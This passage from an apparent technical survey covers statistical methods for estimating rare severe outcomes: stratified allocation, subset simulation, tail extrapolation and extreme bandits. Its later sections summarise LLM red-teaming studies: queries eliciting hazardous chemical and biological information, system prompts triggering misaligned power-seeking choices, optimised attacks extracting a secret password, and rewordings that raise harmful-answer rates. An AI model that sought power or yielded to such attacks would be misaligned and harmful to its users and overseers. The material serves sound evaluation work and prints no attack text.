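No allocation is best for several quantiles at once. With the runs divided for the 1-in-100,000 quantile, the 1-in-1,000 quantile has 15 times its minimum variance. The opposite mistake costs a factor of 16. Suppose the evaluator wants the average of these multiples, over all the targets, to be as small as possible. If $f^*_{hk}$ is the best share of stratum $h$ for target $k$, the misallocation formula from the section on Neyman allocation gives

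$$f_h\propto\sqrt{\sum_k (f^*_{hk})^2}.$$

For the three quantiles in the table, the shares are 40% for A, 11% for B, 24% for C and 24% for D. The variances are then 1.6, 1.1 and 1.8 times their minimums, which is a small increase for an allocation that covers two orders of magnitude.

### Strata from a reduced model

Categories of use rarely separate outcomes by severity as neatly as this. *Controlled Stratification for Quantile Estimation* (Cannamela, Garnier and Iooss, 2008) defines strata by the output of a surrogate, which it calls a reduced model. The full model, which takes more computation, runs only on a chosen number of inputs from each stratum.

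One of their designs has four strata: the lower half of the surrogate's outputs, the upper half except for the top $2\delta$, the next $\delta$, and the top $\delta$. Each stratum gets a quarter of the runs, so half of them go to the top $2\delta$ of inputs. The variance of the estimated exceedance probability is about $\delta/n$ for plain sampling. How this design compares depends on the surrogate:

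- If the surrogate is uninformative, the variance doubles to about $2\delta/n$. The two large strata contain almost all the severe outcomes but get only half the runs.
- If the surrogate is so good that practically all severe outcomes come from the top $2\delta$, the variance is at most $2\delta^2/n$. Each of the two small strata has weight $\delta$, $n/4$ runs and a variance per run of at most 1/4, so it adds at most $\delta^2/n$.

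For the 1-in-10,000 quantile, the good case is 5,000 times better than plain sampling, and the bad case is only a factor of two worse. But most of the gain disappears if the surrogate misses even a few severe outcomes. If a fraction $m$ of severe outcomes comes from the two large strata, these strata add about $2m\delta/n$ to the variance. This limits the improvement to a factor of 50 when the surrogate misses 1% of severe outcomes and a factor of 5 when it misses 10%.

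Cannamela and colleagues also give an adaptive version, which uses a pilot to make a first estimate of the quantile and of the Neyman shares at that estimate. They tested it on an artificial function with a known 95% quantile of 3.66. With 2,000 runs and three strata, it reduced the standard error from 0.33 to 0.12. The stratum just below the surrogate's own 95% quantile got 58% of the runs, and the top 5% got 32%. The lowest stratum, with 85% of all inputs, got 10%, and only because the pilot had already used that many there.

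With 200 runs, the adaptive version and the fixed four-stratum design both had a standard error of 0.38, compared with 0.83 for plain sampling. With 100 runs, the adaptive version failed because some pilots gave the lowest stratum no runs. Cannamela and colleagues recommend a fixed allocation for samples that small.

Their real application is a simulated accident in which a nuclear reactor loses its coolant. The simulation has 53 uncertain inputs and takes 20 minutes per run. They had to estimate the 95% quantile of the fuel cladding's peak temperature with fewer than 250 runs. For the surrogate, they fitted a linear formula to 30 runs.

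| Method | Runs | Estimated quantile (°C) | Standard error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,000 | 928 | 6 |
| Plain sampling | 200 | 926 | 12 |
| Strata from the linear surrogate, first test | 200 | 928 | 7 |
| Strata from the linear surrogate, second test | 200 | 929 | 10 |
| Strata from a more complex surrogate | 200 | 917 | 9 |

(The run counts leave out the runs used to fit the surrogates.)

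Plain sampling would need 1.4 to 2.9 times as many runs to match the precision of stratifying with the linear surrogate. The gain is modest, but $\delta$ is only 0.05 here and the surrogate explained just 9% of the variance in temperature.

The more complex surrogate, fitted to 100 runs, explained 66% of the variance but was worse at identifying the hottest 5% of cases. Cannamela and colleagues conclude that a surrogate's accuracy near the quantile matters more than its overall accuracy. Their theory supports this, but the reactor results are weak evidence. The estimate of 917°C is only about one combined standard error below the 928°C from 1,000 plain runs, and its standard error lies between those of the two tests with the linear surrogate.

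Nuclear engineers often need an upper limit on the quantile as well as an estimate. For a 95% quantile, the largest of 59 plain runs is a valid 95% upper limit. This is the simplest case of Wilks's formula, which uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. For the 1-in-10,000 quantile, the same method needs about 30,000 runs. With strata, the largest severity observed is a valid limit if $3\max_h(w_h/n_h)$ is at most $\delta$, so proportional allocation is again best when the evaluator knows only the weights.

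### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk is a quantile of the loss on a portfolio over a fixed period, such as the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded within two weeks. The 1999 study by Glasserman, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin estimates the probability of exceeding a loss near that quantile. Their later paper, *Variance Reduction Techniques for Estimating Value-at-Risk*, shows that reducing the variance of this probability estimate also reduces the variance of the quantile estimate.

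The surrogate is a quadratic formula that approximates the loss from changes in prices and interest rates. The study combines stratification with importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution in which large losses are common. Each run has a weight, the likelihood ratio, equal to the input's original probability density divided by its density under the altered distribution. The strata are 40 intervals of the surrogate's output, all equally likely under the altered distribution.

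A pilot of 200 runs leaves five runs per stratum, far too few to estimate 40 standard deviations. Glasserman and colleagues therefore tried three ways of smoothing the estimated shares: fitting a bell curve to them, merging neighbouring strata, and doing both. In each case they spread 20% of the runs equally across the strata. The table shows the factor by which variance fell relative to plain simulation, for losses with a probability of about 0.5%. The quadratic formula for the hedged portfolio has no linear term in the asset prices.

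| Method | Portfolio of options | Hedged portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling alone | 54 | 29 |
| With 40 strata and equal runs | 454 | 48 |
| With a fitted bell curve | 1,431 | 133 |
| With merged strata | 2,602 | 71 |
| With both | 1,454 | 127 |
| With the best allocation | 4,986 | 200 |

Across all the portfolios and loss levels in the study, the best of the three rules did 2.6 to 10 times better than equal allocation. Merging strata worked best when the loss was mostly linear in prices, and the bell curve worked best when the loss was strongly curved. On average, a pilot of 80 runs did almost as well as one of 200, though results varied more between pilots, and using 400 runs added very little.

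These results show that even a crude pilot can find most of a good allocation when the strata lie in order along a single scale. The shares then rise and fall smoothly, so neighbouring strata provide information about each other, which four unrelated categories of use would not. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Glasserman and colleagues calculated the variances of the smoothed allocations from a formula without doing the main runs, and they did not count the pilot runs.

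The study also asks whether importance sampling is still useful once the evaluator can choose the allocation. In theory it adds almost nothing if the strata are narrow intervals of the likelihood ratio, which in this study is the same as narrow intervals of the surrogate's output. Suppose a narrow stratum has probability $\pi$ under the original distribution and $\pi'$ under the altered one. The likelihood ratio inside it is nearly constant and equal to $\pi/\pi'$. If $v$ is the standard deviation of the exceedance indicator in the stratum, weighting changes it to $v\pi/\pi'$. The stratum's contribution to the variance, for each run it gets, is then

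$$\Big(\pi'\cdot\frac{\pi}{\pi'}\,v\Big)^2=(\pi v)^2,$$

the same as without importance sampling. The altered distribution cancels out.

The simulation results are consistent with this. For the hedged portfolio with the same 40 intervals, stratification alone reduced the variance by a factor of 47 with equal runs per interval and 206 with the best allocation. When Glasserman and colleagues added importance sampling, the factors were 48 and 200.

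Importance sampling is still useful for deciding where to draw the boundaries. When the intervals were equally likely under the original distribution, the gains fell to factors of 1.3 and 50. Each interval then holds 2.5% of cases, so the top one contains nearly all losses above the 0.5% level, and these make up about a fifth of its cases. Even if every run goes to that interval, the variance per run is $0.025^2\times0.2\times0.8$, or 0.0001, a fiftieth of the variance under plain simulation. To do better, the evaluator has to divide the top interval further.

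### Splitting strata towards the tail

Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2025) prove in *A novel stratified sampler with unbalanced refinement for network reliability assessment* that dividing a stratum into smaller ones never raises the variance under proportional or Neyman allocation. For Neyman allocation, this holds because $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is concave in $p$, so its average over the parts can't exceed its value for the whole. Splitting can raise the variance if every stratum gets the same number of runs, because each new stratum leaves fewer runs for the others.

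Chan and colleagues study networks such as power grids, with strata defined by how many components have failed. They first search for the smallest number of failed components that can bring the whole network down, then give no runs to strata with fewer failures. This is safe as long as the search has found the true minimum.

Systems without such a rule need another way to find the boundaries. Chakroborty and Shields (2025) argue in *The tail wags the distribution* that stratified sampling has historically worked poorly for reliability problems because nobody could place strata near the failures without searching the whole input space. Older methods divided the space into a grid, which becomes impractical with many inputs.

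Their alternative, tail stratified sampling, divides the inputs by probability density. The central stratum contains the most typical inputs, those with density above some threshold. The next contains inputs between that threshold and a lower one, and so on. If each stratum takes nine tenths of the remaining probability, the weights are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, much like those in the four-category example. The evaluator can draw independent samples directly from each stratum and needs to know only whether each run failed. If sampling stops at some depth, the total probability of the failures left out is at most that of all the inputs left out.

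The method works well only if failures come from unusual inputs, as they often do in buildings and bridges. A language model may also fail on ordinary requests, in which case the outer strata don't separate risky inputs from safe ones.

"Unusual" is ambiguous when there are many inputs. For a large number of independent normal variables, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell far from it. Chakroborty and Shields accept that the best definition of the tail depends on the problem. The evaluator must also know the input density, which is rarely available for user prompts.

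### Subset simulation and RareTrap

Subset simulation moves towards the tail of the outputs instead of the inputs, so the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance where the severe outcomes come from. It usually works as follows:

1. Run the system on $N$ random inputs, and set the first threshold at the severity that the top 10% exceed.
2. Keep those inputs as starting points. Change each one slightly, run the system on the new input, and keep the change only if the severity is still above the threshold. Repeat until there are $N$ inputs above the threshold.
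3. Set the next threshold at the severity that the top 10% of these exceed, and continue until at least 10% of the inputs reach the target severity.

Each threshold estimates a quantile. The first estimates the 1-in-10 severity, the second the 1-in-100 severity, and so on. The probability of reaching the target is the product of the fractions that pass each step. After three thresholds, it is $0.1^3$ times the fraction of the current inputs that reach the target.

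By design, each tenfold step gets about the same number of runs. This is the best choice for a product of equally likely steps, because their squared relative errors add up. If the $N$ inputs at each level were independent, each step would add $9/N$ to the squared relative error. With $N=1{,}000$, reaching a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes four levels and about 3,700 runs, and the relative error would be 19%. Plain sampling would need about 278,000 runs for the same error.

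In practice the error is larger, because each input at the deeper levels is a modified copy of an earlier one. Chakroborty and Shields note that the error also grows with the number of levels, and that a run can miss a separate group of severe inputs if no starting point is near it. A stratified estimate is a sum, so an error in one stratum doesn't multiply through the others, but the method requires strata with known weights.

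RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, applies subset simulation to language models. Step 2 is the main obstacle because there is no obvious way to change a prompt slightly. RareTrap starts from a list of 200 random numbers and converts it into a prompt of 40 tokens (words or parts of words), using the word representations of a small language model. Small changes in the numbers then produce related prompts. The method needs only the tested model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

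Eshra and colleagues measured two kinds of severity, how long the reply is and how repetitive it is. They began each test with 200 prompts and stopped there if at least 20 replies reached the target. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on ten open-weight models. The rest took at most four levels, or 3,700 runs.

On the same set of possible prompts, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, the estimated 1-in-10, 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 quantiles, and about one reply in 3,000 reached 20,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the 1-in-10 quantile was 3,706 tokens and 1.3% of replies reached 20,000, nearly always because hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance.

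Eshra and colleagues also ran plain sampling in four settings, and in each the average of five RareTrap runs fell within plain sampling's 95% confidence interval. They do not claim that RareTrap is accurate for much rarer events. They also warn that ties, such as many replies of exactly the same length, can make the top 10% ill-defined and so bias the estimates.

A larger problem for forecasting is that the prompts don't come from real users. Using a different small model to generate them changed some estimates by a factor of almost 60, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often such replies occur in use. An evaluator who draws prompts from logs knows how common each category is but has no list of numbers to adjust, so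 for real use the main tools are still the choice of strata and the allocation between them.

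## Allocation when the tail must be extrapolated

If the threshold lies beyond every observed severity, no stratum has exceedances to count, so the evaluator can only fit a curve to the most severe outcomes and extend it. This changes the best allocation, because the error of an extended curve grows much more slowly than the error of a count as the target becomes rarer.

### The variance of an extrapolated probability

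In a Pareto tail, the probability of exceeding a severity $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. A tenfold increase in severity divides this probability by 10,000 when $\alpha=4$, but only by 100 when $\alpha=2$.

To fit such a tail in stratum $h$, the evaluator chooses a fitting threshold $u_h$ that a modest fraction of the runs exceed, such as the top 5%. Suppose $k_h$ of the $n_h$ runs exceed it. The Hill estimator of the tail index is the reciprocal of the average of $\ln(X/u_h)$ over those $k_h$ severities. The estimated probability of exceeding a distant threshold $x$ is then

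$$\hat p_h=\frac{k_h}{n_h}\Big(\frac{x}{u_h}\Big)^{-\hat\alpha_h}.$$

Its variance is easiest to find on a logarithmic scale, where

$$\ln\hat p_h=\ln\frac{k_h}{n_h}-\hat\alpha_h\ln\frac{x}{u_h}.$$

The first term has a variance of about $1/k_h$, as for any count of rare events. In the second term, each $\ln(X/u_h)$ follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so $\hat\alpha_h$ has a relative variance of about $1/k_h$. The variance of the second term is therefore $d_h^2/k_h$, where

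$$d_h=\alpha_h\ln\frac{x}{u_h}$$

is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of exceeding $u_h$ and that of exceeding $x$. The two errors are independent, and for small errors the variance of a logarithm equals the relative variance, so

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_h)}{p_h^2}\approx\frac{1+d_h^2}{k_h}.$$

*Second-Order Refined Peaks-Over-Threshold Modelling for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Beirlant, Joossens and Segers, 2009) gives this variance for large samples and the bias that arises when the tail is only approximately Pareto.

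Counting has a relative variance of about $1/(n_hp_h)$, which equals $e^{d_h}/k_h$. To match the relative variance of extrapolation, counting needs about 13 times as many runs when the target probability is 500 times smaller than the probability at the fitting threshold, and about 21,000 times as many when it is 5 million times smaller.

### Dividing the runs

Let $\varphi_h$ be the fraction of runs above the fitting threshold, so that $k_h=\varphi_hn_h$. The variance of the overall estimate is

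$$\sum_h\frac{w_h^2\,p_h^2\,(1+d_h^2)}{\varphi_h\,n_h},$$

and the same argument as for Neyman allocation gives

$$n_h\propto w_h\,p_h\sqrt{\frac{1+d_h^2}{\varphi_h}} .$$

The square-root rule for counted failures allocates runs in proportion to $w_h\sqrt{p_h}$. The rule for extrapolation uses $p_h$ itself instead of its square root, and the factor $\sqrt{1+d_h^2}$ offsets only a little of the decline in $p_h$. Extrapolation therefore concentrates runs on the strata that contribute most to the target. Allocating runs by share of failures is close to the best rule when the evaluator extrapolates and the $d_h$ are similar, but it is no better than plain sampling when the evaluator counts failures.

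The four-category example has no Pareto tails, so this example uses two new strata. Stratum 1 has weight 0.99 and exceedance probability $x^{-4}$. Stratum 2 has weight 0.01 and exceedance probability $x^{-2}$. The evaluator has 10,000 runs and fits each tail to the top 5% of its stratum.

| Threshold $x$ | Stratum 2's share of exceedances | Its share of runs, counting | Its share of runs, extrapolating | Relative error, counting | Relative error, extrapolating |
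|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 9% | 23% | 55% | 18% |
| 30 | 90% | 23% | 77% | 116% | 21% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 98% | 197% | 29% |

At a threshold of 10, the strata contribute about equally to the failure probability, but stratum 1 gets three times as many runs because its tail must be extrapolated further, over a factor of 500 in probability compared with 5 for stratum 2. At a threshold of 100, stratum 2 contributes about 100 times as much as stratum 1 and gets almost all the runs, but still produces only about one severity above 100 on average. Proportional allocation would give stratum 2 only 100 runs, with five severities above the fitting threshold, and the relative error would be about 280%.

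The formula gives stratum 1 too few runs, so a floor is worthwhile here too. At this threshold, stratum 1 gets 237 runs and has only about 12 observations above its fitting threshold. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) gives the condition that, for this kind of extrapolation to be reliable in large samples, the logarithmic distance must be small compared with $\sqrt{k}$. In stratum 1 the distance is 15.4 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 3.4. If the estimated tail index were one standard error too low, at 2.8 instead of 4, stratum 1 would seem to contribute almost as much as stratum 2. With a floor of 1,000 runs, a one-standard-error mistake would add only about 9% to the total, and by the formula the overall variance would rise by just 6%.

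The shares are also harder to estimate from a pilot. A tenfold error in an estimated $p_h$ changes the stratum's runs relative to the others by a factor of nearly ten, compared with 3.2 when failures are counted. A small error in a tail index can easily produce a tenfold error in $p_h$.

*Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (Ahn and Kim, 2025) proves that for extreme enough thresholds, the source with the lightest tail is the safest, whatever the sources' other differences. Its algorithm estimates the tail indices while sampling, but it is designed to pick the safest source, not to estimate a weighted sum.

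### Strata that share a tail index

The rule changes if the evaluator has good reason to think that all strata have the same tail index and differ only in scale. Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, combine the Hill estimates from several samples into one. When the samples are independent, the weights that minimise the variance are proportional to the $k_h$. The error in the common index then affects all strata together, and the variance of the overall estimate is about

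$$\sum_h\frac{w_h^2p_h^2}{\varphi_hn_h}+\frac{\big(\sum_hw_hp_hd_h\big)^2}{\sum_h\varphi_hn_h}.$$

If the evaluator fits the tail to the same fraction of runs in every stratum, the second term doesn't depend on the allocation. Minimising the first gives $n_h\propto w_hp_h$, so each stratum's share of the runs is its share of the exceedances. The runs from every stratum are now used to estimate the index, so a stratum whose tail must be extrapolated further no longer needs extra runs.

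Daouia and colleagues also provide tests for equal indices, and an evaluator should run one before pooling. In the two-stratum example, the assumption of equal indices is badly wrong. Suppose the evaluator draws inputs in natural proportions and fits a single tail to the top 5% of all severities. Stratum 1 supplies most of those observations, so the estimated index settles at about 3.8. The estimated probability of a severity above 100 is too low by a factor of about 50, however many runs there are.

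### A fitting threshold that is too low

The same bias can occur within one stratum. Beirlant and colleagues test their methods on a mixture in which the exceedance probability is one third of $x^{-2}$ plus two thirds of $x^{-4}$. The lighter component noticeably affects only the lower part of the tail. If the evaluator fits to the top half of the data, the Hill estimate of the index converges to 2.8 instead of 2, and the estimated probability of exceeding 100 is too low by a factor of 14. Fitting to the top 5% gives an index of 2.2 and an estimate that is 42% too low on average, although its standard error with 100,000 runs is only about 10%.

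This bias remains however the runs are divided among the strata. Raising the fitting threshold reduces it but increases the variance. In stratum 2 of the earlier example, with $x=100$, fitting to the top 1% instead of the top 5% multiplies the variance by 2.8. Extra runs therefore help most if the evaluator uses them to raise the threshold.

Beirlant and colleagues instead add a parameter that describes how the tail departs from a Pareto shape. Their estimate of the reciprocal of the tail index has no bias in large samples, but its variance is four times that of the Hill estimator for this mixture and nine times for a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. They applied the method to 371 car-insurance claims of at least €1.2 million. Over a wide range of fitting thresholds, they estimated a chance of about 0.75% that such a claim exceeds €7 million, close to the observed three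 in 371. The agreement is reassuring, but it tests the fitted curve only within the range of the data.

The tail may change shape beyond the observed data. For example, if severity is measured by reply length, a limit on length cuts off the tail, and a Pareto fit then overestimates the risk. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of extrapolation methods, calls their performance extremely difficult to evaluate in practice.

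An evaluator can at least choose which way to err. For stratum 2 at $x=100$, a tail index that is 10% too high cuts the estimated probability almost in half. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) rescales the Hill estimator so that the chance of overestimating the index falls exponentially with the number of observations in the fit, at a rate the user controls. The rescaled estimate tends to make the tail look heavier than it is.

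### Dangerous inputs that the sample misses

A stratum can also look light because its few dangerous inputs were never in the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculate how likely this is. If a dangerous kind of input has frequency $\epsilon$, the chance that it is absent from $m$ evaluation runs but present among $N$ inputs in deployment is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\big].$$

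For a frequency of one in 100 million, a million evaluation runs and ten billion deployment inputs, the chance is 99%.

Allocation for extrapolation makes this problem worse because it takes runs away from strata whose tails look light. Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs in stratum 1 has an exceedance probability of $x^{-1}$ instead of $x^{-4}$. These inputs make the overall probability of exceeding 100 almost 11 times as large. The formula gives stratum 1 237 runs, which have a 79% chance of including none of these inputs. The allocation for counting gives it 4,975 runs, which reduces that chance to 0.7%.

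Drawing a few of these dangerous inputs isn't enough, because the ordinary ones still dominate the fit. Even with unlimited runs, a fit to the top 5% gives an index of 3.9 and underestimates stratum 1's contribution by a factor of about 650. The dangerous inputs don't account for half of the exceedances until the severity reaches 10, which happens in one run in 5,000. To get 50 observations above that level, the evaluator would need 250,000 runs in stratum 1. Putting the dangerous inputs in their own stratum takes far fewer runs, if the evaluator can recognise them.

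Sorting prompts by topic may not achieve this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around any safeguards. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the worst rewording. An evaluator who tested one wording per topic could easily conclude that the topic was safe.

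### Forecasting rare language-model behaviours

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extrapolation to predict failures in deployment from an evaluation that may contain none. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to draw out hazardous information. They measure a query's severity by its elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the tested model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a small but measurable $p$ even if no sampled answer is harmful. In most experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific sentence or keyword, whose probability they could calculate without sampling any answers.

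They convert $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score,

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

and extend it to rarer queries. Since $\psi$ is the logarithm of $Y=1/(-\ln p)$, the line means that $S$ is proportional to $Y^{a}$, which is a Pareto tail in $Y$ with tail index $-a$. The method is thus the one described above, with a regression instead of the Hill estimator. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by extreme value theory and partly by an analogy with the scaling laws of model training.

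They tested forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, on two Claude models and the corresponding base models. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest scores.

| Forecast | Straight line | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
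| Fraction of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within one order of magnitude of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude implies that the forecasts outside that range were probably off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line was too low in 34% of cases and the normal distribution in 72%. Underestimates give false reassurance. In a test with 100,000 different system prompts, the line's estimates of the fraction that triggered a misaligned choice, such as seeking power, were off by an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the normal distribution.

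Much of the remaining error may be noise from fitting to only ten observations. With $k=10$ and a target 1,000 times rarer than the fitting threshold, the variance formula gives a standard error of 2.2 on the log scale, or a factor of nine. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, at the sample sizes in one of their experiments, a better estimator could cut the regression's mean squared noise by at most about half.

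They also find errors that better estimators wouldn't fix. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In another experiment, a model was supposed to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts contains none of these about 87% of the time, and the fitted line then describes only the ordinary attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model to make its worst failures more predictable. An evaluator who knew about the optimised attacks could instead sample them as a separate stratum.

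Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the use of fixed sentences as a proxy for harm. They estimate the probability of any harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests were good predictors of the worst risk in the other 70%. This is an easier test than forecasting a much larger deployment, because nearly every request in the 70% had a close paraphrase in the 30%.

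Jones and colleagues generated the same number of queries for every substance and made a separate forecast for each, without weighting the substances by how often users ask about them. They did not study how to divide an evaluation between kinds of query. Their closest experiment to allocation was choosing between two models for writing attack queries, one of which costs 10 to 100 times as much per query as the other. Given a fixed budget, choosing by forecast identified the model that would find the more dangerous query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

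## Sequential sampling towards the heaviest tail

Under the allocation rule for extrapolated tails, the evaluator gives most runs to strata with heavy tails, but first has to identify them. Research on the extreme bandit problem, also called the max-k problem, offers methods for this. In this problem, an investigator draws from several sources, one draw at a time, and tries to maximise the largest value found. Vincent Cicirello and Stephen Smith posed it in 2005 for randomised search, where only the best solution counts. In an evaluation, a source is a stratum, a draw is a run and the value is the run's severity.

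### Extreme regret

Let $X_{h,t}$ be the severity that run $t$ would have in stratum $h$, and let $I_t$ be the stratum that the method chooses for that run. The extreme regret after $n$ runs is

$$R_n=\max_h \mathrm E\Big[\max_{t\le n}X_{h,t}\Big]-\mathrm E\Big[\max_{t\le n}X_{I_t,t}\Big].$$

The first term is the expected largest severity found by someone who knows the best stratum and samples only there. The second is the expected largest severity found using the method.

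If severity in a stratum exceeds $x$ with probability $Cx^{-\alpha}$, the largest of $n$ values usually lies near the severity that one value in $n$ exceeds, which is $(nC)^{1/\alpha}$. For large $n$, its expected value is about

$$(nC)^{1/\alpha}\,\Gamma(1-1/\alpha),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The scale $C$ matters at first, but the tail index $\alpha$ sets the power of $n$, so the stratum with the smallest index eventually wins.

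That stratum need not have the highest average. Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017), in *Max K-armed bandit*, test their methods on three Pareto sources:

| Source | Tail index | Scale $C$ | Mean | Expected largest of 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 100,000,000 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 5,800 |
| 3 | 10 | 100,000 | 3.5 | 11 |

Source 1 never produces a value below 3.4, while half the values from source 2 are below 1.6. An ordinary bandit algorithm favors the source with the highest average, so it would settle on source 1 and miss values hundreds of times larger.

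### How ExtremeHunter works

Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, had a security problem in mind: finding the compromised computer in a network by looking for the largest bursts of traffic. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, needs to know the total number of runs $n$ in advance. It works as follows:

1. Draw a minimum number of runs from every stratum.
2. Estimate each stratum's tail index. One method counts the values above some high level and the values above $e$ times that level. For a Pareto tail the second count is smaller by a factor of about $e^{\alpha}$, so the logarithm of the ratio estimates $\alpha$.
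3. Estimate the scale $C$ from the fraction of values above a high level, using the estimated index.
4. Calculate an optimistic forecast of the largest value that $n$ runs in the stratum would produce.
5. Do the next run in the stratum with the highest forecast, update that stratum's estimates and repeat from step 4.

The forecast in step 4 is

$$B_h=\big[(\hat C_h+e_h)\,n\big]^{\gamma_h}\,\Gamma(1-\gamma_h),\qquad \gamma_h=\frac{1}{\hat\alpha_h}+g_h,$$

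where $e_h$ and $g_h$ are margins of error that shrink as the stratum gets more runs. If $\gamma_h$ is 1 or more, the forecast is infinite. A stratum can therefore have a high forecast because its tail looks heavy or because it has had few runs, the same kind of optimism that MC-UCB applies to standard deviations.

The theory requires each tail to be approximately Pareto, in the sense that

$$\big|\Pr(X_h>x)-C_hx^{-\alpha_h}\big|\le C'x^{-\alpha_h(1+\beta_h)} .$$

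This is the second-order Pareto condition. The number $\beta_h$ describes how quickly the tail approaches its Pareto shape, and it is infinite for an exact Pareto distribution. For the mixture of $x^{-2}$ and $x^{-4}$ in the previous section, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1.

The evaluator has to supply a number $b$ that is no larger than any of the $\beta_h$. ExtremeHunter uses $b$ to set how far into the tail it looks and how wide its margins of error are. An earlier result by Alexandra Carpentier and Arlene Kim shows that no test can reliably tell two values of $\beta$ apart for all distributions of this kind, so the evaluator can't learn $b$ from the runs. Every tail index also has to be above 1, because otherwise the expected largest value is infinite and the regret has no meaning.

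Under these conditions, Carpentier and Valko prove that for large $n$ the regret, as a fraction of the best achievable result, is at most a constant times

$$n^{-b/((b+1)\alpha^*)},$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the smallest tail index. The bound is better when the heaviest tail is very heavy, because such a stratum is easy to recognise. With $b=1$ and $\alpha^*=2$, it shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many runs.

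Carpentier and Valko compare ExtremeHunter with two other methods. One is UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that looks for the highest mean. The other is ThresholdAscent, which favours the sources that produced the largest values so far but has no theoretical guarantee. They ran three tests:

- With three exact Pareto sources, the heaviest tail also had the highest mean. ExtremeHunter found it, but UCB found it sooner. ThresholdAscent sometimes failed to find it within 10,000 draws.
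- In the second test, two sources had tail indices of 1.5 and 3, and the third returned zero 80% of the time and otherwise had an index of 1.1. The mixed source has a mean of 2.2, compared with 3 for the source with index 1.5, but its expected largest value in 10,000 draws is about 10,500 compared with 1,240. ExtremeHunter did best here, and UCB settled on the wrong source.
- The third test used traffic records from five office laptops, with the number of network events in four seconds as the value. ExtremeHunter again beat both alternatives.

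### A limit on what any method can guarantee

Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, question both the definition of regret and whether a general guarantee is possible. If severity has an upper limit, as reply length does, any method that keeps sampling every stratum eventually gets close to that limit, so its regret falls to zero even if it allocated samples badly. They propose instead to count how many runs the method needs to match the expected result that the best single stratum reaches in $T$ runs.

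By this measure, they prove that no method can do well on every problem. For any method and any number $K$ of strata, there are distributions for which the method repeatedly needs, as the budget grows, about $K$ times as many runs as someone who knew the best stratum. An equal split already guarantees that factor, since $KT$ runs put $T$ in each stratum. So without assumptions about the tails, no method has a better guarantee than an equal split.

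The proof uses strata whose outcomes are nearly always harmless. The rare severe outcomes come in levels, each far more severe and far rarer than the last, and each level occurs in only one stratum, chosen at random. Knowing which stratum contains one level doesn't help predict which contains the next. A real system could behave like this if each new kind of failure had a different cause.

They also show that "the best stratum" may not be the right standard. Suppose that stratum 1 always produces a severity of 0.5, while stratum 2 produces 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With two runs, the expected largest severity is 0.5 from stratum 1 alone, 0.44 from stratum 2 alone and 0.625 from one run in each. (Their own version minimises a cost, but the arithmetic is the same.)

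The result doesn't contradict Carpentier and Valko's theorem, because the second-order Pareto condition rules out such strata. If a tail keeps its shape, moderately severe outcomes indicate which strata will produce the extreme ones. Nishihara and colleagues accept that methods may do better than their bound in practice, but they doubt that such tail assumptions hold for tuning machine-learning models, the application they had in mind.

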